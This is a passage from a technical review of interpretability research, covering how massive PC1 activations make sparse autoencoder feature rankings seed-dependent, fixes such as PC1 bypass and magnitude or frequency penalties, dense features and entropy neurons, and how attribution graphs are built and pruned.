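*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and removed random sets of features. Features that recurred in nearly every run contributed far more to reconstruction and prediction than features that recurred in almost none. But the features that Delisle and Tan blame make up only about 1% of a dictionary, so random sets would contain few of them. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence. In addition, PC1 was probably less dominant in Gerasimov and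 colleagues' GPT-2 data. Their autoencoders explained 89% of the variance, and a PC1 with a 97% share would explain more than that by itself.

### Why each run rebuilds PC1 differently

Suppose an activation has a value of 100 along PC1 and zero in every other direction. A feature that points along PC1 can reconstruct it with an activation of 100. Two features that point 60 degrees to either side of PC1 can also reconstruct it if each has an activation of 100. One writes 50 along PC1 and 86.6 along a perpendicular direction $u$, and the other writes 50 along PC1 and −86.6 along $u$. The parts along $u$ cancel, which leaves 100 along PC1.

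For a value $a$ along PC1 and any angle $\theta$ below 90 degrees, the two features and their activations are

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\, v_1 \pm \sin\theta\, u, \qquad z_\pm = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}$$

The direction $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to PC1, so there are infinitely many exact solutions. If a second run finds a $u$ perpendicular to the first, its features have a cosine similarity of only $\cos^2\theta = 0.25$ with those of the first run, so they don't count as shared even though both pairs are exact solutions. TopK limits how many features are active but not how strongly they activate, so it doesn't favor any of these solutions.

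Removing one of the two features leaves 50 along PC1 and an error of 86.6 along $u$, where the correct value is zero. Removing both leaves no error along $u$. A single feature can therefore look very important only because removing it breaks a cancellation.

The results from the trained dictionaries are consistent with this account. Features with an alignment below 0.01 recur at the normal rate. Each dictionary also has 38 to 106 partly aligned features, which Delisle and Tan call tiles because they jointly cover PC1. At most 2.6% of these tiles recur. The rare features with an alignment of at least 0.6 recur in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries have none. Tiles account for 2 to 66 times their proportionate share of the total ablation damage, depending on the model.

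The proof covers only an isolated PC1 signal, and real activations contain much more. Delisle and Tan retrained just the PC1-aligned features from 40 random starts across eight models, and none came within 1% of the original error. So the alternatives are not interchangeable once the rest of a dictionary is in place, and different runs probably learn the aligned features and their neighbours together.

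### Testing the explanation

If a broken cancellation causes the damage, removing only the part of a feature's output that lies outside PC1 should do nearly as much damage as removing the whole feature. In GPT-2, this partial removal reproduced 97.5% of the damage summed over the top 50 features. The figure was 92% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 88% in Pythia-1.4B and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

Removing all 50 features together changes the pattern, because their errors outside PC1 can then cancel. The table shows the rise in loss for Qwen-2.5-7B, in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per predicted token.

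| Removal of the top 50 features | Whole output | Part along PC1 | Part outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, damage summed | 5.50 | 0.28 | 5.07 |
| All at once | 5.65 | 4.43 | 1.98 |

Removing one feature leaves the other 49 to supply most of PC1, and the damage comes from the uncancelled remainder. When all 50 are removed, most of the damage comes from losing PC1. This comparison is the clearest evidence for the cancellation account because the features are the same in both rows.

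Delisle and Tan also added a penalty on the sum of activations, $\beta\sum_j z_j$, to the training objective. In the example with 60-degree features, the activations add up to 200, compared with 100 for one aligned feature, so the penalty should favour aligned features. They trained GPT-2 autoencoders with several values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.3$, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1%.

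This shows that the lack of a magnitude penalty permits the instability, but not all of the gain comes from PC1. The same penalty raised sharing from 65.8% to 94.8% in autoencoders trained without PC1 in their input, so it also stabilises other features. It increased the number of features partly aligned with PC1 from 65 to about 1,300, and 72% of them recurred, whereas the simple theory suggests that it would gather PC1 into one or two aligned features.

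A more targeted test initialized one feature along PC1 without changing the objective. In GPT-2, this reduced the median number of tiles from 65 to one and raised top-50 sharing from 5.5% to 68%. It also raised the error outside PC1 from 14.9% to 16.5% and reduced the number of live features by about a quarter, so it is more useful as evidence than as a fix.

### Other ways to rank features

Replacing a feature with its average instead of zero doesn't help, as top-50 sharing in GPT-2 was 4% with averages. The earlier ablations showed that replacing a massive activation with its average is harmless, but those averages came from the positions where it occurs. A tile that is active on few tokens has an average near zero over the whole text, so replacing it with that average is nearly the same as setting it to zero.

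Delisle and Tan got a better result by replacing only nonzero activations with other nonzero values of the same feature. This raised sharing to 83% in GPT-2, probably because a tile's value hardly varies at the first token, so the replacement preserves the cancellation. The same method gave only 52% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

The choice of measure matters most for the Gemma models. When Delisle and Tan ranked features by zero ablation, 87% of the top 50 recurred in Gemma-2-2B and 92% in Gemma-2-9B, compared with 58% of the whole dictionary in each. When they ranked features by activation times gradient, which is how attribution patching estimates the effect of zeroing them, the figures fell to 45.5% and 16%. A Gemma ranking that is reliable with exact ablation may therefore be unreliable with gradients.

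### Bypassing PC1 or excluding aligned features

In PC1 bypass, the analyst subtracts the PC1 part of each activation, trains the autoencoder on what remains, and adds the PC1 part back to the reconstruction. This preserves the signal the language model needs for its attention sinks without requiring the autoencoder to represent it.

For an existing autoencoder, the analyst can exclude features with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the ranking, which removes 0.7% to 3.9% of live features. The table shows the percentage of features that recur in another run.

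| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 47.0 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 81.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 49.0 | 13.0 | 87.0 | 83.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 62.4 | 4.0 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
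| Llama-3.1-70B | 56 | 38 | – | 84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

Exclusion, which leaves the first position out of the loss used for ranking, does about as well as bypass for choosing features and requires no retraining. In GPT-2, it too raised sharing to 70%. It is unlikely to work as well in Qwen-2.5-7B or the larger Pythia models, where PC1 still dominates without the first position.

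Bypass also improves the dictionary. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in the standard autoencoders for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were aligned with PC1. Bypass reduced the error outside PC1 by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 1% to 5% in the other models. It also reduced the extra loss from replacing the model's activations with reconstructions, by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by at most 11% in the others. Bypass stores one additional number per token, but this explains almost none of the gain in Qwen-2.5-7B. With 63 active features plus the PC1 value, the autoencoder kept 99.4% of the improvement.

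The drawback is that part of the activation stays outside the dictionary, and the model depends on that part. Fixing the PC1 value at its overall average raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2. Using the average for the same token position instead had almost no effect in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, so an analyst can treat PC1 in those models as fixed at each position. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this still raised the loss to 4.44, so the PC1 value must vary between texts in ways that affect the model's predictions, and a circuit may need to include it as a node.

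In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues extend the idea from one fixed direction to a learned 24-dimensional channel beside the autoencoder. On Gemma-2-2B, the channel improved the accuracy of classifiers that use a few features. Removing the channel's contribution raised the model's loss 7.5-fold, while removing the top 24 principal components raised it 2.8-fold, so what the channel captures beyond those components also matters.

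### Penalties, normalisation and filtering

A magnitude penalty needs no PC1 estimate, but its strength is hard to transfer between setups. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also limited the size of gradients, an autoencoder trained with the same $\beta$ of 0.3 had only 53 live features and explained no variance outside PC1. ReLU autoencoders, which rely on such a penalty for sparsity, had 95% to 100% top-50 sharing in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested. But they reconstruct less well than TopK autoencoders. At about 63 active features in GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues measured 83% of variance explained for ReLU and 89% for TopK.

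Delisle and Tan also compared several ways of preparing the activations. They undid each preparation before measuring the error, so the results below are comparable within a model. Every method in the table used 64 coefficients, and normalisation also stored two extra numbers per token. An error of 1 means the reconstruction outside PC1 is no better than using the average activation.

| Method | GPT-2, error outside PC1 | GPT-2, loss | Qwen-2.5-7B, error outside PC1 | Qwen-2.5-7B, loss |
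|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.137 | 4.114 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Bypass | 0.134 | 4.116 | 0.202 | 2.465 |
| Normalising each token | 0.138 | 4.129 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
| Training without extreme tokens | 76.9 | 5.320 | 253 | 2.866 |
| Whitening | 0.134 | 4.136 | 0.196 | 2.465 |

Normalising every token to the same length makes the reported score less misleading, because long vectors no longer dominate it. But normalising didn't improve the reconstruction in either model, and it made the reconstruction much worse in Qwen-2.5-7B. Outside PC1, whitening did about as well as bypass, but it raised Qwen-2.5-7B's total error to 2.4 times the standard value because it gives PC1 no priority.

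An autoencoder trained without extreme tokens fails on those tokens. An analyst can still use it, but has to keep the model's own activations for any token above the cut-off. In GPT-2, its error on the remaining tokens was about the same as the standard autoencoder's. In Qwen-2.5-7B, filtering made the fit worse even on ordinary tokens, raising the error outside PC1 from 28% to 34%.

### Released dictionaries

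Many analysts download autoencoders instead of training them, so Delisle and Tan compared the error outside PC1 with the total error for several public collections. They used texts of 128 tokens, except for Pythia, which they tested on longer texts.

| Collection | Median ratio of error outside PC1 to total error |
|---|---|
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen Scope, extreme tokens removed | about 1.03 |
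| Gemma Scope 2 | 2.1 |
| Pythia | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope, Llama Scope, OpenAI's GPT-2 | 1.02–1.05 |

The Qwen Scope result depends on whether the analyst filters out activations with extremely large norms. According to the Qwen Team's report, *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the developers removed such activations during training, most often at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, but the report gives no cut-off. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, one of these autoencoders had a total error of 102% on all tokens, which is worse than always guessing the average. The error fell to 24% after Delisle and Tan applied their norm filter, with a cut-off of five times the median.

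At layer 30, the same filter raised the total error from 7% to 28%, while the error outside PC1 stayed near 30%. The extreme tokens had made the fit at this layer look better than it was.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes dividing all activations by one fixed number. This keeps the vectors' relative lengths the same, so it can't reduce the PC1 share. OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders normalise each token separately. Their ratio is 1.03 in the normalised activations and 10.9 after conversion back to the original scale.

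The ratio varies somewhat between layers, which the medians don't show. In the original Gemma Scope, it reached 1.56 at the middle layer of Gemma-2-9B. These ratios also measure only fit, not whether important features recur. McDougall and colleagues released versions of some of their autoencoders trained with additional random seeds, so recurrence can be tested on those without any training.

### Whether the new top features are more useful

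Recurring features are not necessarily easier to interpret. Delisle and Tan had one language model describe each of the top 100 features and another use the description to predict where the feature was active. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. With Qwen writing the descriptions and Mistral testing them, bypass raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.55 to 0.73 in Pythia-1.4B. Randomly chosen features in the standard GPT-2 dictionary already averaged 0.75, so the standard ranking had been selecting features with unusually low scores.

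Bypass lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 in Gemma-2-2B. The Llama tiles are active almost only at the start token, a pattern that is very easy to describe, so they can score high even though only 3% of them recur. A good description therefore doesn't show that a feature is reproducible.

Bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model on a test that classifies texts by sentiment, topic or emotion using 20 selected features. The test picks the features that best separate the classes, so it would rarely pick tiles anyway.

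The clearest practical benefit came in editing the model's behaviour. Delisle and Tan selected five features from each top 50 and copied their activations between sentences with singular and plural subjects. They counted an edit as successful if it switched the preferred verb between "is" and "are" and a control edit, which changed only another noun, did not.

| Model | Standard top 50 | After exclusion | Bypass |
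|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The standard ranking did no better than random features in the first four models. One likely reason is that when both sentences start with the same token, a tile at that token has the same activation in each, so copying it changes nothing. The corrected rankings avoid this problem, but their success rates are still low outside Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. A related test on the task of supplying a recipient's name gave at most 12% in any model.

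### The same problem in a vision model

Massive activations also distort the fit of autoencoders for images. In DINOv2-base, the first principal component (PC1) holds 96% of the variance across image patches. Delisle and Tan measured an autoencoder error of 1.3% in total but 34% outside PC1. Bypass reduced the error outside PC1 only to 33%.

Registers removed the discrepancy between the two scores. In a version of the model trained with four registers, PC1 accounted for 4% of the variance, and the error was 43% overall and 44% outside PC1. Redirecting the output of 50 neurons into an added register, without retraining the model, had nearly the same effect.

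But both remedies made the dictionary as a whole less reproducible. The share of features that recurred across seeds fell from 29% to 17% with bypass and 16% with trained registers. These autoencoders were trained on only 512 small images, so the exact percentages may not generalise, but the results suggest that fixing the score can leave seed dependence unchanged or even increase it.

### Choosing features for a circuit

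Researchers use ablation rankings to decide which features to include in a circuit. In a model like GPT-2, a ranking by zero ablation would fill the circuit with tiles. Each would pass a necessity test, because removing it damages the model's output when the autoencoder's reconstruction is in place. But an analyst who used another seed would get a different set and could confirm it just as convincingly.

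Patching between prompts gives some protection because tiles at a shared first token then have no effect, but tiles at later positions still can. It is safer to compute PC1 at the autoencoder's layer, exclude features aligned with it from the ranking, and treat PC1 as a separate component. The analyst can then test whether PC1 differs between the prompts, as they would for an attention sink.

Even with bypass, much of the dictionary depends on the seed. The share of all features that recur across seeds ranges from 44% in GPT-2 to 68% in Llama-3.1-8B, and GPT-2's share is slightly lower than without bypass. About 13 of GPT-2's top 50 features have no match in another run.

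Longer training makes features more consistent across runs, but only up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8% of features still recurred in almost none of the other runs. These features spanned much the same subspaces in different runs, which suggests that the autoencoders covered the same region of activation space but divided it differently. If a circuit depends on such a feature, the analyst should test the whole subspace, because the individual direction may be specific to one training run.

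## Features and neurons active on most tokens

A sparse autoencoder is meant to describe each token with a few specialised features, but some of its features are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. At the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 100 of 16,384 features are dense (active on more than 10% of tokens), and only a few of these reconstruct PC1. The evidence suggests that the directions covered by the rest are a real part of the model's activations, not artefacts of training, and that the model uses at least some of them. However, the way an autoencoder divides those directions into features is partly arbitrary.

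### Opposed pairs

An autoencoder feature's activation can't be negative, so a single feature can represent only the values on one side of zero along a direction. If the residual stream's value along a direction $u$ varies between −3 and +3, a feature that writes $u$ can represent the positive values, and the autoencoder needs a second feature that writes $-u$ for the negative ones. One of the two is active on almost every token, but they are never active together.

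Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found that dense features tend to come in such pairs. For each feature $i$, they looked for the best opposite among all other features $j$:

$$s_i = \max_{j\neq i}\;\cos(e_i,e_j)\,\cos(d_i,d_j)$$

Here $e$ is the direction a feature reads and $d$ the direction it writes. The score is close to 1 if both cosines are close to −1. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but the dictionaries contained none. Most features active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, and frequent features also scored high in GPT-2 and in both types of autoencoder that the group tried. An opposed pair is therefore best read as one signed quantity represented by two dictionary features.

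### Retraining without the dense directions

If the training procedure produced dense features regardless of the data, new ones should form after the existing ones are removed. Sun and colleagues tested this at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. They removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they trained another after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary features. The autoencoder trained without the dense subspace learned virtually no dense features, while the control still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 features. The number of dense features also levelled off within about 100,000 training steps, so longer training didn't get rid of them.

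This shows that dense features depend on particular directions in the activations, but not that the model uses those directions. Features that only reconstruct a constant offset would also disappear if an analyst removed the offset, and some dense features point along the autoencoder's bias, which tends towards the average activation.

*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) provides some evidence that dense features affect the model's output. Its autoencoders are trained using the gradient of that output, which should favour features that influence it. With 32 features active per token, they had more features active on over 10% of tokens than the other types compared, even though their median feature was rarer (active on 0.24% of tokens, against 0.43% for TopK). If dense features had no influence on the output, we would expect this training to produce fewer of them.

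### What dense features represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features of Gemma 2 2B into six classes with automated tests.

| Class | What the features represent | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | Rank correlation with the distance above 0.4 in size |
| Context binding | The topic under discussion, which differs between texts | More than 75% of changes under steering go the expected way |
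| Null space | Directions with almost no direct effect on the next token | More than 0.2 of the encoder's weight in the ten weakest output directions |
| Alphabet | Next tokens that begin with a certain letter | At least 90 of the 100 most affected tokens share the letter |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Word class predicts activity with a score above 0.75 (0.5 is chance) |
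| PC1 | The first principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

Features for word class and for position within a sentence or paragraph are mostly in early layers, context-binding features are in the middle, and alphabet features become dense only at the last layer. The paragraph features do not respond to line breaks that an experimenter inserts for formatting, so they seem to follow real paragraph boundaries.

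Context-binding features are the most awkward for circuit analysis because their meaning changes between texts. In one text, an opposed pair at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, it separated healthcare from a press conference. To test whether such pairs affect the model's output, Sun and colleagues removed both directions while the model continued a text, then added one back at twice its earlier strength. A language model judged whether the continuation resembled passages of the same text where that feature had been active. For two of the best pairs, 77% and 82% of the changed judgements were in the expected direction. With passages from other texts, 53% to 80% of judgements were inconclusive, compared with 2% to 5% with passages from the same text.

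A fixed label such as "casino facts" would therefore be wrong on the next prompt. However, these are the highest-scoring pairs, and Sun and colleagues can't rule out that these pairs represent a general property that is hard to put into words.

The classes cover less than half of the dense features, and some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of rarer signals. The cut-offs are also matters of judgement.

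### Why transcoders can differ

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a brief inspection of the ten densest features in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Six had a plausible interpretation, mostly to do with grammar or tokenisation, such as content words, commas, line breaks and tokens unlikely to end a sentence. Such dense features are surprising in a dictionary this large, which has ample room to split them into rarer ones. However, the sample is small, and the interpretations are based on where the features are active, without interventions.

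Anthropic found no pairs of these features with opposite output directions. Even the two features with the most contrasting meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for tokens that could end one, had output directions with a cosine similarity of only −0.14. The features for content words, line breaks and commas had fairly similar directions, with cosine similarities of about 0.5.

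The difference probably comes from what each network has to reproduce. An autoencoder must rebuild the whole activation, whether or not the next layer uses all of it, so it needs features for both $u$ and $-u$ if the value along $u$ can be positive or negative. A transcoder only has to reproduce what an MLP adds. Suppose an MLP writes a vector $p$ when the value along $u$ is positive and an unrelated vector $q$ when it is negative. Two transcoder features could then read opposite directions but write $p$ and $q$. If the value along $u$ doesn't affect the MLP's output, the transcoder needs no feature for it. It needs a pair with opposite inputs and outputs only where the MLP responds to $u$ roughly linearly, so that reversing the input reverses the output.

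The two comparisons also measured different things. Anthropic compared only the directions that features write to, so some of its dense features could still read from opposite directions.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

A single neuron can affect every possible next token at once. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons with unusually large weights, reasoning that training penalises such weights, so they should remain only where they are useful. In a retrained GPT-2 Medium, the neuron with the 15th-largest weights was in the last layer, where it could only affect the output. Yet its direct effect on the logits, the scores that softmax turns into next-token probabilities, varied less between tokens than any other neuron's. Raising its activation made the predictions less certain but left the ranking of tokens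 mostly unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues called it an entropy neuron because entropy measures how spread out a prediction is.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out the mechanism. The output matrix of GPT-2 Small turns 768 coordinates into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on any of them. Entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions. This makes the vector longer, so the final normalisation divides everything else by a larger number. If a neuron adds a vector $b$ that is perpendicular to the final residual vector $x$ and has no direct effect on the logits $z$, the new logits are approximately

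$$z' = z\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2}}$$

With $\lVert x\rVert = 100$ and $\lVert b\rVert = 75$, every logit shrinks to 80% of its value, so the order of the tokens stays the same. If the top token's logit was 10 above each of 1,000 others, its lead drops to 8 and its probability falls from 96% to 75%.

Any method that holds the normalisation denominator fixed, including direct logit attribution and attribution graphs, will miss this effect. Stolfo and colleagues replaced neurons' activations with their averages, once normally and once with the denominator fixed. The two results were about the same for 100 random neurons but differed substantially for six entropy neurons, some of which had only a small fraction of their effect when the denominator was fixed. In an attribution graph, a feature with the same role would have an edge of almost zero to every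 output.

When a text repeats itself, GPT-2 Small predicts the next token with high confidence. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activation from the text's first occurrence reduced the entropy of these predictions by up to a further 70%. By lowering the model's confidence, the neuron slightly increases the loss when a confident prediction is right and prevents a large loss when it is wrong. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in five model families, including LLaMA2 7B.

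Baroni and colleagues later confirmed the role of normalisation by testing their versions of GPT-2 that lack it. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the three strongest entropy neurons reduced entropy by over 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the versions without normalisation, the same ablation had almost no effect.

The null-space features of Gemma 2 2B seem to belong to a similar mechanism. At layer 25, only 0.4% of all features align with the weak output directions, but 40% of dense features do. Sun and colleagues found that removing the direction of one such feature, 14325, changed the entropy far more than removing random features, and most of the change disappeared when they froze the RMSNorm scale. This is the best evidence that at least some dense features are real parts of the computation, because the intervention links them to a mechanism that researchers had already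 found in neurons.

Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons have a global effect too, but direct logit attribution can detect them because they act on the logits directly.

### Neurons that switch attention heads on and off

Other neurons control how much a later head attends to the first token. In the median head of the retrained GPT-2 Medium, the first token's output vector is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so attention to it acts as an off switch. Gurnee and colleagues scored each pair of neuron and head by

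$$h = (W_Q\,w_{\text{out}})\cdot k_{\text{BOS}}$$

where $w_{\text{out}}$ is the direction the neuron writes, scaled to length 1, $W_Q$ is the head's query matrix and $k_{\text{BOS}}$ is the first token's key. A positive score means that the neuron turns the head's query towards the first token and should quieten the head.

The top-scoring neuron in layer 4 for one head in layer 5 was tested by deleting its contribution from that head's input and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. When the neuron had been active, the deletion reduced the head's attention to the first token and increased the norm of the head's output, as predicted.

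A circuit that includes a head's off state should also include the components that control that state, and $h$ identifies candidates using the weights and one key vector. It is only a heuristic because it ignores the other tokens' keys. For example, a neuron that raises every token's attention score equally could have a high $h$ but no effect, since softmax would cancel the change. Testing the candidates also requires exact patching, because attribution patching can miss them when the head's attention is saturated.

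### Firing often and having many connections

How often a feature is active and how many components it affects are separate properties. In an attribution graph, the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$. The feature's firing frequency is how often its activation $a_s$ is above zero, while its connectivity depends on how many of its virtual weights $w_{s\to t}$ are large.

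In a 128-token text, a feature for a massive activation at the first token is active on less than 1% of tokens, but most later heads may read it. A null-space feature can be active on a large share of tokens and have almost no direct connection to any logit. It still rescales every logit through normalisation, so it counts as highly connected only if the analyst measures total rather than direct effects.

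Gurnee and colleagues found another reason not to equate the two. In the three small models they studied, almost all of the most frequently active neurons write in roughly the opposite direction to the one they read, with cosine similarities as low as about −0.8. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. Gurnee and colleagues don't explain this pattern, but such a neuron would partly cancel the signal that activates it, which could leave less of that signal for later layers to read.

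### Dropping, penalising or grouping dense features

Dropping the dense features is the simplest way to get a readable circuit, but at the last layer of Gemma 2 2B it would discard much of what controls the model's confidence and the first letter of its next token. Dropping only one feature of an opposed pair is worse because it keeps the signal's positive values and loses its negative ones.

Another option is to prevent dense features during training. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the usual sparsity penalty depends only on the average firing frequency. For example, 100 features that are each active on half of all tokens cost the same as 50,000 features active on 0.1%. They added a term that grows with the square of each feature's frequency $p_i$, which makes the penalty proportional to

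$$\sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the new term starts to dominate. On Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated features above 10% and made reconstruction only slightly worse.

Under this formula, the penalty could also hide the problem. With $p_0 = 0.1$, a feature active on half of all tokens receives a penalty of 3.0, while five features that each cover a fifth of those tokens receive a total of 1.0, even if the split is meaningless. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, calling it "sweeping the problem under the rug". A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* added that dense features might be the axes of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would move the dictionary further from the model's real structure. One of the developers replied that something like this was quite plausible.

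According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every model in this Gemma 3 collection was trained with a frequency penalty, and McDougall and colleagues report that an aggressive version of the penalty left no features active on more than 10% of tokens. The absence of dense features in these dictionaries is therefore not evidence that Gemma 3 lacks dense signals. The collection also includes transcoders with a skip connection, a linear map from the MLP's input straight to its output. This connection can carry dense linear signals without using any features, but that part of the computation then bypasses the nodes of the graph.

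Grouping dense features into one node keeps their signal but loses their individual labels, so the node would combine position, topic and confidence. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper on the same question, supports grouping. It found that autoencoders with different seeds learn the same dense subspace but different dense features within it. A circuit that includes a single dense feature may therefore depend on the seed, while one that includes the whole subspace shouldn't. The group also has to change with depth. In Gemma 2 2B, layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both.

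A reasonable compromise is to merge each opposed pair into one signed node, which loses almost no information, and to keep a node separate only if an intervention supports its proposed function. The analyst can group the remaining nodes and swap their whole subspace between the two prompts. If the swap changes the answer, the group belongs in the circuit even though its nodes are unlabelled. The swap should let the normalisation scale change, because holding it fixed would miss any effect on confidence.

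## Counting connections in feature graphs

After choosing which features to keep, analysts can graph the connections between them and look for hubs, the features with the most edges. The number of edges depends heavily on how the analyst builds the graph. Attribution graphs leave out effects that pass through attention weights and normalisation, which hides some hubs. Raw virtual weights produce too many edges, because they connect almost every feature to every later one.

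### Building and pruning an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues compute edges one target at a time. They run a backward pass from the direction the target reads, with the model's nonlinear parts frozen, and compare the result with what each earlier node writes. Leaving out the frozen normalisation factors, the virtual weight is

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\text{paths}} e_t^\top\,\pi_n\cdots\pi_2\,\pi_1\,d_s$$

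where $d_s$ is the direction the source writes and $e_t$ the direction the target reads. A step $\pi$ changes nothing if the path stays in the residual stream. If the path goes through head $h$ from position $j$ to position $i$, the step is $A^h_{ij}M_h$, where $M_h$ is the product of the head's output and value matrices. An edge through a single head is therefore proportional to that head's attention weight.

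About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Almost none of these edges have a weight of exactly zero, so without pruning, nearly every feature connects to every later feature it can reach, and counting edges doesn't identify the hubs.

Pruning ranks nodes by their influence on the output. The method takes the absolute value of each edge and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $A$ now stands for the matrix of these rescaled edges, with one row per target, the combined strength of all paths is

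$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

A node's influence is the average of its entries in the rows of $B$ for the candidate outputs, weighted by each output's probability. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of all influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of edges about 500-fold.

The threshold limits how many connections a hub can appear to have. For one prompt about an acronym, thresholds of 95%, 90%, 80% and 70% left 236, 137, 55 and 27 nodes, so a feature in the smallest graph can have at most 26 connections.

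Taking absolute values can also favour hubs over the features that matter. Suppose a feature receives +50 from one hub, −48 from another and +3 from a feature that represents the prompt's topic. The hubs' contributions nearly cancel, so the topic feature supplies 3 of the net input of 5. But it accounts for only 3% of the sum of absolute values, so pruning could remove it and keep both hubs.

Connection counts also depend on the type of transcoder. A cross-layer feature writes to every later layer, so it has direct edges to nodes that a single-layer feature would reach only through intermediate features. On a prompt about capitals, graphs from cross-layer transcoders had an average path length of 2.3, compared with 3.7 for single-layer ones. In another example, a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features collapsed into features at layer 1. Graphs with shorter paths are easier to read, but some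 of their connections may stand for chains in the original model.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention sink can receive most of the attention and still have only weak edges in the graph. In the median head of GPT-2 Medium, the first token's output vector is 19.4 times shorter than average, so with 90% of the attention it contributes only $0.9/19.4$, or 0.046, of an average vector's length. The other tokens share the remaining 10% and together contribute up to 0.1.

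The larger omission is whatever changes the attention to the sink. Suppose a head gives 30% of its attention to a sink, 50% to a landmark's name and 20% to other tokens. A feature at the attending position is lowering the sink's score by 3. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, derive how attention changes when a contribution $c$ to the score of token $k$ disappears. The attention on every other token is divided by

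$$r = 1 - A_k\,(1-e^{-c})$$

If $A_k = 0.3$ and $c = -3$, then $r = 6.7$. Removing the feature would reduce attention to the landmark from 50% to 7% and raise attention to the sink to 90%. The feature therefore makes every edge from the landmark through this head almost seven times as strong, but no edge in the graph represents this effect.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example of this kind of omission. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows information flowing from the "B" token to the output. It doesn't show how the model identified B as the correct option, which is the main question, because that information affects where heads attend.

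Their intervention tests can't detect such omissions because the tests also keep attention fixed at its original values. With attention fixed, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. This is good evidence for the paths in the graph, but it doesn't show that the graph is complete. Direct edges are almost certain to pass the test because the intervention repeats the linear calculation that produced them, so the useful check is whether effects further along the path match.

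Frozen normalisation is probably another source of error. One layer after a perturbation, the frozen model's response had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the real model's, and the match got worse over later layers. The size of the response deviated much more than its direction, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing normalisation caused this difference.

### Explaining attention scores with pairs of features

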